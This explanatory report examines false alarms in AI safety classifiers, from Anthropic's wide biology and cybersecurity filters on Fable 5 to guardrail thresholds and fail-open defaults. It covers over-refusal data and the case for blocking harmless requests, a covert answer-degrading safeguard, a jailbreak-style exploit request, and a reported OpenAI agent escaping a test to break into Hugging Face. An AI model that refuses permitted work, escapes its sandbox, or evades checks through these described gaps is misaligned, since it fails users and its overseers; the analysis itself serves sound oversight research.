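*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex can otherwise work freely. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, so it rejects about 1%, and some of those rejections are presumably correct. OpenAI also reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves. This drop is not evidence of accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would reduce interruptions at least as much.

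The published rates for agents and chatbots count different things:

| System | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final constitutional classifier system | Queries flagged | 0.05% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Tool calls by Anthropic staff blocked | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | Actions sent for review and rejected | About 1% |
| Claude Code auto mode at Gusto | Sessions with at least one denial | About 10% |

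Most of the spread could come from the choice of unit. If one Codex action in 20 needed review, a 1% rejection rate would mean the reviewer stopped 0.05% of all actions. If the auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of the actions it checked, and a session had 26 such actions, about 10% of sessions would include a denial. The Gusto figure is therefore compatible with the much lower rate among Anthropic's staff, although Anthropic doesn't report how many actions those sessions contained.

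The rates in the table also can't be compared with Unit 42's results for three cloud platforms, because Unit 42 sent test prompts at the strictest settings, while the table's rates come from real use at settings the providers chose.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's systems may mistake legitimate cybersecurity work for misuse and reroute the request to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Security staff are a small group whose requests look unusually suspicious, like the chemists on Claude.ai. If they sent 1% of all requests and OpenAI's systems rerouted a fifth of those, the rerouted requests would make up 0.2% of traffic, which most people would call a very small portion.

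## Frontier models released with wide filters in 2026

The classifiers that flagged 0.05% of Claude queries covered only help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that also covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. The company warned at release that these classifiers would block some harmless requests, and it narrowed them in stages over the next five months.

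### The launch in June

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable class of models, only to a limited group of organisations in Project Glasswing, because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 9 June it released two versions of the next model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing group with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with the filters on, went to everyone. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was largely due to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails.

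The classifiers on Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal.

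The biology filter was especially wide. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. In one of its tests, Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need that skill because they use modified viruses to deliver genes, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. For the time being, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

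Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions. This is a flag rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, a 5% rate would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the rate of the weapons-only system. The average also doesn't show which users were most affected, as with chemists under the earlier classifiers. If 2% of sessions concerned biology, all of them could have fallen back with the overall rate still below 5%.

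Users began complaining within a day. Claburn (2026) collected several complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the classifiers flagged the word "cancer". Other users reported trouble when editing a security architect's résumé or working on lab management software. These reports show that the classifiers made some absurd mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because nobody counted the harmless prompts that went through.

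Famulare ruled out files and tool calls as the cause of the flagged "hello!", but he didn't mention memory, the notes that Claude keeps from earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A disease researcher's saved notes could easily look like biology to the classifiers. Memory is only a guess at the cause, but it would explain why one account had the problem in nearly every session.

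### A hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made its answers less useful, without telling the user, when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. It could do this by altering the prompt or by steering the model's internal computations. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations probably sent much more than 0.1% of all traffic, so the safeguard would probably affect less than 30% of their requests.

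*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep the full model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity.

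Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible may therefore have increased false positives, and Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more of them. But users who get a weakened answer without notice can't report the mistake or take the question to another model, so it would be hard for anyone outside the company to check that hidden false positives are rare. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

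### A test with 120 exam questions

Within days of the launch, a pseudonymous tester published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice set that Anthropic had used to test its chemical weapons classifiers. Each question ran in its own Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the answer's letter. A script counted a question as blocked if it produced the usage-policy error. The tester then ran the same questions on Opus 4.8 as a control.

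| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Total | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture. The new classifiers blocked nine of 15 college chemistry questions, whereas Anthropic's earlier chemical weapons classifiers added refusals on 1.50% of MMLU chemistry questions. The difference comes mostly from scope, since the earlier classifiers targeted a short list of weapons and the new ones targeted almost anything in the field.

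The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects. The classifiers blocked 72% of questions in the four biology, chemistry and medicine subjects and none in the other four. The tester also counted the virology blocks as false positives, although virology was included as a subject the classifiers were expected to flag. Without virology, the classifiers blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%) in the remaining three biology, chemistry and medicine subjects.

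The rates for single subjects are rough because each had only 15 questions. The true block rate could be as low as about 82% for high-school biology, where every question was blocked, and as high as 18% for computer security, where none were. The tester emphasises that Fable blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test also covers one short period, and the tester notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time without changing the model. The tester's identity is unknown, but the method is simple enough for anyone with access to repeat.

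Anthropic later confirmed the main result. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If the classifier's job was to stop dangerous requests, the giraffe question was a false positive, but the classifier was probably doing what its developers had trained it to do. A more accurate classifier would not have helped the student until Anthropic changed the policy.

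The tester got an error message where a chat app user would have got an answer from Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120 questions in the control run, so falling back to it would have made very little difference to a student. A program without a fallback would have lost 43 answers, and the tester warns that one such error can stop a larger automated job.

### The suspension and the safety margin

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next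 day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

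By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented little direct harm, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But the company had just lost its new product for almost three weeks because of a missed request. In the cost rule for setting a threshold, a government's power to withdraw a model raises C_FN, the provider's cost of a missed attack, even if the miss hurts nobody. The provider then has a reason to lower its threshold, which would give programmers more false alarms.

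Anthropic also used the post to explain its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it knowingly blocks. Anthropic wants to block both ambiguous and harmful requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, a boundary drawn exactly where ambiguity begins would let some of these through, so Anthropic draws it further towards the plainly safe requests. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

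The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which get only one narrow kind of request past the classifier. If the boundary is far enough from the dangerous requests, such a jailbreak may unblock only something harmless. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were of this kind.

Better training can shrink the margin, because a more precise classifier needs less room for error. But some margin will remain as long as the provider wants certainty. Harmless requests inside it are blocked by design, whereas flagging "hello" is a mistake. If a test counts both as false positives, the developer can't tell which problem to fix.

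### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data | Block all |
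| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks to test a system), exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
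| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware, studying for certificates | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The bottom two rows contain work that Anthropic would prefer to allow but sometimes blocks. Someone who asks which services are visible on a public server may be compiling an inventory for an employer, but the classifier will often block the request anyway. Debugging, which is in the benign row, was one of the two activities that the July classifier flagged more often.

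Some of the boundaries are hard for any classifier to follow. Reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst trying to get a captured sample to run in a test environment to watch what it does might need both. The line for finding vulnerabilities depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. When a programmer asks Fable to check a file for security holes, nobody knows yet which flaws it will find, so a classifier that reads the request can only guess the category.

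Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The category therefore contains many harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose and does not describe as false positives of the classifier.

### What the filters cost on coding tasks

In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent since its return. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that Fable 5's weights hadn't changed.

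Comparing Fable and Mythos can measure this kind of loss, because the two are the same model with different filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next version on 1 September, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 completed the tasks where the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable's score. The gap is about 8% of Mythos's score. paddo attributes the whole gap to the safeguards and says the tasks involve no cybersecurity. Some of the gap could be due to chance, since agents often score differently when they repeat a test.

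This method doesn't require labeling which requests were harmless, and it measures completed work instead of flags. But it undercounts false alarms, because a task still earns credit if Opus 4.8 finishes it. The results also go out of date quickly. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them can change whenever Anthropic retunes the classifiers.

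### Narrower filters from August to November

Anthropic changed the biology filter on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company said users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

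If the June filter had blocked nearly all biology queries and people kept asking the same things, an 85% cut would leave about one biology query in seven falling back. Some of those would be research questions that Anthropic still meant to block. The company said it had verified that the new classifier would generally still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from better discrimination rather than a looser boundary. Rerunning the 120 exam questions would be an easy way to check the gain for students.

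In August Anthropic gave the 85% as the fall in all biology fallbacks. In September it described the same 85% as a fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had been on elementary questions, or if fallbacks on research questions had fallen just as much.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The filter still blocked the model from writing exploits and redirected penetration testing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs to Opus. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5, and in the same announcement called this 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from the policy change, since the new rules allow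 vulnerability searches that the old rules correctly blocked.

On 9 November, Anthropic announced another version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and again credited the safeguards with allowing it to offer Fable to all users. Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures are consistent if roughly three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research.

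Multiplying the successive cuts suggests that by November cybersecurity blocks had fallen to about 16% of their July level and biology blocks to about 9% of their June level.

| Change | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| July: new classifier | More false alarms, no figure | Not announced |
| August: rewritten biology rules | Not announced | About 85% fewer fallbacks |
| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session | No further cut announced |
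| November: Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer blocks | About 40% fewer blocks |

These products are only rough guides, because the September figure is for Claude Code, while the November one also covers the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. All the figures count both correct and mistaken blocks. Blocks on Fable can also fall without any improvement in the classifier, because biologists and security staff who were often blocked may have stopped asking or moved to Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as the previous ones. If so, most of the fall comes from harmless requests no longer being blocked, but the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

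### Earlier release against lost work

Anthropic defended the wide filters by arguing that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. The timing supports that estimate, since Anthropic took 59 days after launch to produce a much more precise biology classifier. Meanwhile, lawyers and accountants could use Fable 5 with hardly any interruptions. Biologists whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 got about the same answers as they would have if Anthropic had delayed the release.

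The company also argues that a narrower filter would have been dangerous, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere, and US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Under the cost rule, blocking a very large number of harmless requests is justified if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

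Critics reply that the filters withheld the model from the people who could do the most good with it. Anthropic itself believes that AI's greatest opportunity is in biology and medicine. Its broad block on elementary questions lasted two months, but professional biology research was still mostly blocked in November, five months after the launch. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained on X that Fable would not help people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He was reacting to the hidden limit on AI development, but the objection applies equally to the biology filter.

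Security staff have a similar complaint about urgent work. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, describes how an autonomous OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's team tried to reconstruct the attack with AI, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit almost like using it. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, a model it ran on its own servers. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use. Falling back to Opus would not have helped, since Opus refused too. As with the student defenders in Scale's competition data, these refusals may have come from classifiers or from the models themselves.

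David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls this a "safety penalty". Attackers can choose a local model with looser limits, while a company's security team often depends on a cloud provider's policy and loses minutes during an attack. He recommends that security teams measure how often AI refuses their requests and prepare an alternative they control.

Both sides' arguments depend on what other models can do. If an attacker can get the same help from a local model, blocking it on Fable burdens defenders and protects almost nobody. Bianco's argument is therefore strongest for low-risk dual-use work, which Anthropic says it would mostly prefer to allow. It is weaker for skills that only the strongest models have, because the attacker has no local substitute. Fable's classifiers blocked both kinds of work.

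The comparison with a delayed release also leaves out some burdens on users. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged message may then trigger another block. Users who have turned off automatic switching have to edit or resend the message. Under the terms on Anthropic's help page in October, users also pay for requests that a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks before any output from Fable appears, and they pay separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic bills for these blocks to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September, and it doesn't charge for blocks of this kind in cybersecurity.

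### Access for verified professionals

Anthropic's remedy for professionals is an identity check. If the classifier can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker by the prompt, the provider can verify the tester in advance and apply a looser filter to that account. This applies the cost rule's higher cut-off to users the provider knows to be legitimate.

Anthropic runs two such programs. The Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added Mythos 5.1 on 6 October and expanded the program to three tiers, so that a security team can apply for the level of access its work requires. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed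 for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. It enrolled its first participants in late August, when Anthropic was still telling biologists and chemists outside the program that they would be limited to Opus models.

By November both programs covered Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Companies on Claude's enterprise plans can also use Mythos without joining either program, through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities. Because the product limits what the model does, the provider has less need to know who the user is.

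Verification helps people whose employer can vouch for them, but it will probably do less for a student, a freelance security researcher or a scientist at a small laboratory with no compliance staff. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which left out defenders elsewhere. Mythos users also have to accept that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. A laboratory that Anthropic wrongly turns down stays behind the wide filter for all its work, and an attacker who steals a verified account gets the looser filter.

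These access programs also can't replace a more accurate general classifier. A pupil asking about giraffes or a patient asking about a lab result will never apply for access, so only the August changes helped them.

OpenAI has combined similar measures in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the first model the company classed as highly capable in that field and the first it trained directly to identify vulnerabilities. OpenAI reroutes some traffic to GPT-5.2, much as Anthropic falls back to Opus, and offers vetted defenders a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its estimate of the rerouted share of traffic can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which counts sessions and includes biology.

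## How deployers respond to false alarms

Anthropic took five months to narrow the filters on Fable, but a company that builds a guardrail classifier into its own product can usually loosen it by changing a setting. If a pharmacy notices that its bot keeps blocking questions about ibuprofen, it can raise the blocking threshold, exempt medical questions, log flags without blocking anything, or remove the check altogether. It also has to decide what happens to a question when the check crashes or times out. Product documentation describes all of these options, and some people have asked for them on support forums and bug trackers.

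### Raising the threshold

The content filters on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sort text about hate, sex, violence and self-harm into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, they block text rated medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can change that cut-off for each category, and separately for prompts and answers.

Moving a filter's cut-off affects harmless and harmful text together. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust that don't endorse them, so a filter that followed the definitions perfectly could still block a history lesson. The definitions also count history and education as safe contexts, which makes it hard to predict how the filter will label a particular lesson. If the developer of a history tutor blocks only high-severity violence,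 the lessons get through, but so do instructions for attacking a person, which Microsoft also lists as medium. The strictest setting can block people who are asking for professional help, because Microsoft's low-severity self-harm category includes personal accounts of seeking it.

The names of the settings can also be confusing. In Azure, "low" is the strictest threshold. In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for language models, "high" is the strictest filter strength. At that setting, according to Amazon's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence. A reply on Microsoft's public support forum, Microsoft Q&A, recommends a new filter "with lowest threshold" to a customer with false positives. Taken literally, that advice would make the filter block more.

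Libraries with numeric thresholds come with default values that their developers chose using their own data. Guardrails AI sets the threshold for its toxic-language check to 0.5 because that worked best in its experiments, and it invites users to try other values. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, which documents part of the LLM Guard library, also uses 0.5 in its example, with a model the company was still testing.

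NVIDIA uses a default threshold of 1,845.65 for a perplexity check that looks for the gibberish some automated attacks add to a prompt. It chose the second-lowest score among 50 such attacks, so the check catches 49 of the 50 by construction. The check flagged 0.04% of NVIDIA's own harmless prompts, but NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English. Deployers of coding assistants or Japanese-language chatbots therefore have good reason to change the default. Raising the threshold may not help with every detector, though, because some give most of their false alarms scores close to 1.

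### Exempting words, users or parts of the prompt

Deployers have to edit a pattern rule to reduce its false alarms, because it has no threshold to raise. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives a sample configuration whose input rail looks for words such as "password", "secret" and "token". The message "I forgot my password" would match, so a help desk that copies the sample has to remove "password" from the rule or write an exception.

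AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a developer can check only what the user typed and leave out system instructions, search results and conversation history. This avoids false alarms on the developer's own instructions, which may well contain words like "ignore". But it also leaves search results unchecked, so a prompt injection planted in a web page can reach the model through them.

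On Azure, an application can name a different filter in a request's header, which overrides the deployment's filter. A hospital could use this to give clinicians a looser filter than the public. A programmer tired of false alarms could also use it to choose a looser filter for every request, and anyone who checked only the deployment's settings would miss the change.

### Logging without blocking

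In April 2025, AWS introduced a detect mode for Bedrock Guardrails, in which the guardrail reports what it would have blocked but lets the text through (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). AWS recommends using it to find false positives and adjust the filters before enforcing them. AWS's newer InvokeGuardrailChecks API only detects. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and the developer writes the code for any action that follows (*Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to model providers and can run other companies' guardrails on them, has a similar "monitor" setting for Lakera's detector.

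Two guardrail libraries with very similar interfaces have opposite defaults. OpenAI's library blocks a flagged request unless the developer suppresses the block, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. The library from the security company Mend only returns a result unless the developer turns blocking on, according to Mend's *Enforcement*. A developer who switched to Mend's library and assumed OpenAI's default would let every flagged attack through.

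Logging is a sensible way to start, but if the developer never turns on enforcement, the guardrail protects users only when somebody reads the log and acts on it.

### When the check fails to run

A guardrail that runs as a separate service can time out or go down. It fails open if the request then goes through unchecked, and fails closed if the application blocks the request.

A guardrail that fails closed blocks benign requests during an outage, which adds to its false positives. With steady traffic, a forty-minute outage would block about 0.09% of a 30-day month's requests, nearly twice the 0.05% that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged. A guardrail that fails open lets requests through unchecked, which weakens protection only slightly if failures are rare and random. A check that normally catches 90% of attacks and fails on 0.5% of requests would still catch about 89.6%. Protection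 drops much more if attackers can cause the failures, or if nobody notices for weeks that the check isn't running.

Vendors have chosen different defaults. The table includes the library in Mend's *Error handling*, the guard for coding agents in Cisco's *Fail modes*, and several products that plug into LiteLLM. LiteLLM has separate pages for three of these, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, *Vigil Guard* and *PANW Prisma AIRS*. It also documents PromptGuard, and the monitoring company Fiddler documents its own product.

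| Product | Default when the check can't run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Request continues |
| Mend's library | Request continues, with the result marked as a failed check |
| Cisco's guard, if it can't be reached | Action continues, with a warning |
| Gray Swan Cygnal through LiteLLM | Request continues |
| Vigil Guard through LiteLLM | Blocks |
| Prisma AIRS through LiteLLM | Blocks |
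| PromptGuard through LiteLLM | Blocks |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Blocks if the service can't be reached, continues if a check inside it fails |

OpenAI's default, which it calls "fail-safe", reports a request as not flagged when a check fails, and OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure. A typo in the configuration could therefore switch off a check for every request. NeuralTrust, another vendor, warns that its fail-open setting applies to every unsuccessful reply, including those for a rejected login or too many requests. An expired key would then disable the check, and an attacker might be able to disable it by flooding the service.

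tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a post on an engineer's blog, claims that almost no team can tell you which way its guardrail fails, because the choice usually comes from error-handling code that nobody thought of as a decision. The post gives no data, but the table makes the claim plausible. The post recommends choosing a failure mode for each use, so that a chat for brainstorming might fail open while an agent that makes payments fails closed.

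### Removing the rail

Azure customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters for hate, sex, violence and self-harm, or to set them to log only. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers", and its documentation says it isn't currently possible to become one. But any customer can turn off the jailbreak detector. An older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* lists that detector as off by default; it is now on by default. Other products make turning off a filter as easy as changing its threshold. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* describes a gateway's version of the same harm filters, in which an administrator enters a severity from 0 to 7 for each category, or −1 to disable it.

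People have asked to remove filters for reasons that were only partly sound. In *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, 9 Spl (2023) wanted to opt out after Azure blocked unremarkable survey responses, arguing that the company, not end users, wrote the prompts. But the prompts included the survey responses, which came from the public and could have said anything. A Microsoft employee pointed the user to the application form.

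Removing a filter may not stop the refusals. Yoshioka (2025) reported on Microsoft's forum that a model on Azure refused a prompt containing only the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake filled with bean paste, but answered when Yoshioka wrote the same word partly in a different Japanese script. Yoshioka said the refusals continued with all the content filters turned off. They may have come from the model itself, or the filters may still have been running on the loosest settings available without approval. A deployer who doesn't check which component is refusing could lose the filter's protection and still get refusals.

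A guardrail can also be inactive even though nobody removed it. By default, LiteLLM runs PromptGuard only on requests that name it, so traffic from an application that leaves out the name goes unchecked.

### How often deployers loosen their rails

No published survey or interview study appears to examine how often companies loosen or remove guardrails on language models, or why. The evidence consists of individual reports and of claims by people who write about or sell these tools.

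Individual reports of false alarms are hard to interpret. In *bug*, a GitHub issue for NeMo Guardrails, a developer called venki-lfc said that a setup copied from NVIDIA's documentation blocked every query, including "Hi". The model had written several friendly sentences about itself when the output rail cut it off. The issue is labelled "cannot reproduce" and "needs info", so the cause could have been a faulty setup rather than the classifier. NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice gives another possible cause for rails that use the main model as a judge, which is that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters sometimes lack the knowledge to judge a query.

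In Microsoft Q&A's *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reported that Azure blocked inoffensive phrases, more often in French than in English, making the assistant unusable. Microsoft says it trained and tested the filters in eight languages, including French. The developer had already tried rewording questions, changing the system prompt and adjusting the filter settings. Another thread concerns filters that blocked clinical transcripts. People post on these forums because something has gone wrong, so the threads can't be used to estimate what share of deployers have the problem, and posters rarely report what the deployer finally did.

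There is better research on how computer security analysts respond to false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) summarises several studies. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed seventeen professionals, who routinely added exceptions to noisy detection rules and rarely went back to them. Analysts in another study described false-positive rates near 99%, by which they probably meant the share of alerts that were false. A third study measured the alerts in one security centre, which received 24,000 to 134,000 a day. True attacks caused 0.01% of them. In another 49%, the rule had worked as written but the activity had a legitimate business reason, much as a filter might block a history lesson because its definition of violence includes the Holocaust.

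### The 2% ceiling

Developers are sometimes told that a guardrail does more harm than good once its false-positive rate passes 2%. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on tianpan.co, makes this claim right after a sentence about OR-Bench, which suggests that the figure comes from that benchmark. The post gives no quotation or page number, and the claim has no known primary source. OR-Bench is an unlikely one, because it tests chat models on machine-written prompts and has no users who could lose trust in a product.

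The cost rule also implies that no single ceiling is right for every deployment. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Harmless requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 222 |

If 1% of requests are attacks, the classifier is worth having when a missed attack does more damage than about two false blocks. If 0.01% are attacks, a missed attack has to do more than 222 times as much damage as a false block. An agent that can send money might meet that condition, but a recipe assistant probably wouldn't.

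The post's advice is more useful than its 2% limit on false positives. It suggests collecting 500 to 1,000 queries from a product's own users, having people who do the job label them, and tuning the classifier until it flags less than 1% of the harmless ones. But a sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If the classifier flagged 7 of 500 harmless queries, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.9%, so the deployer couldn't tell whether it met the 1% target or exceeded the 2% limit.

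### Exclusions that accumulate

Detection rules for computer networks are the closest measured parallel, because some of them have a public history. Each rule is a search that security software runs on every log record, for instance to raise an alert when a program reads the memory where Windows keeps login credentials. If a legitimate program keeps triggering it, a maintainer adds an exclusion for that program. SigmaHQ is a public collection of about 3,100 rules that many organisations contribute to and copy, with a version history going back to December 2016.

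Dhananjeyan and U studied 8,234 revisions that changed the logic of 2,355 rules. For each revision they compared three counts before and after the change: the number of exclusion conditions (E), the number of values listed inside those conditions (V), and the number of conditions that select records to alert on (S). They counted the revision as a narrowing if

(E rose, or E stayed the same and V rose) and S did not rise

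The requirement about S excludes revisions that make a rule detect something new and add an exception to make that workable. Counting V matters because 31% of the revisions that narrowed a rule only added an entry to an existing list, and comparing the rule's structure would miss that change.

Maintainers narrowed rules 1,642 times and undid a narrowing 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, using a method that accounts for exclusions still in force when the data ended. About three-quarters of the removals came within a year. One rule excludes everything in the Windows "Program Files" folder, with a request in a comment that users replace the folder with the specific programs they run.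 That exclusion had not changed in three and a half years.

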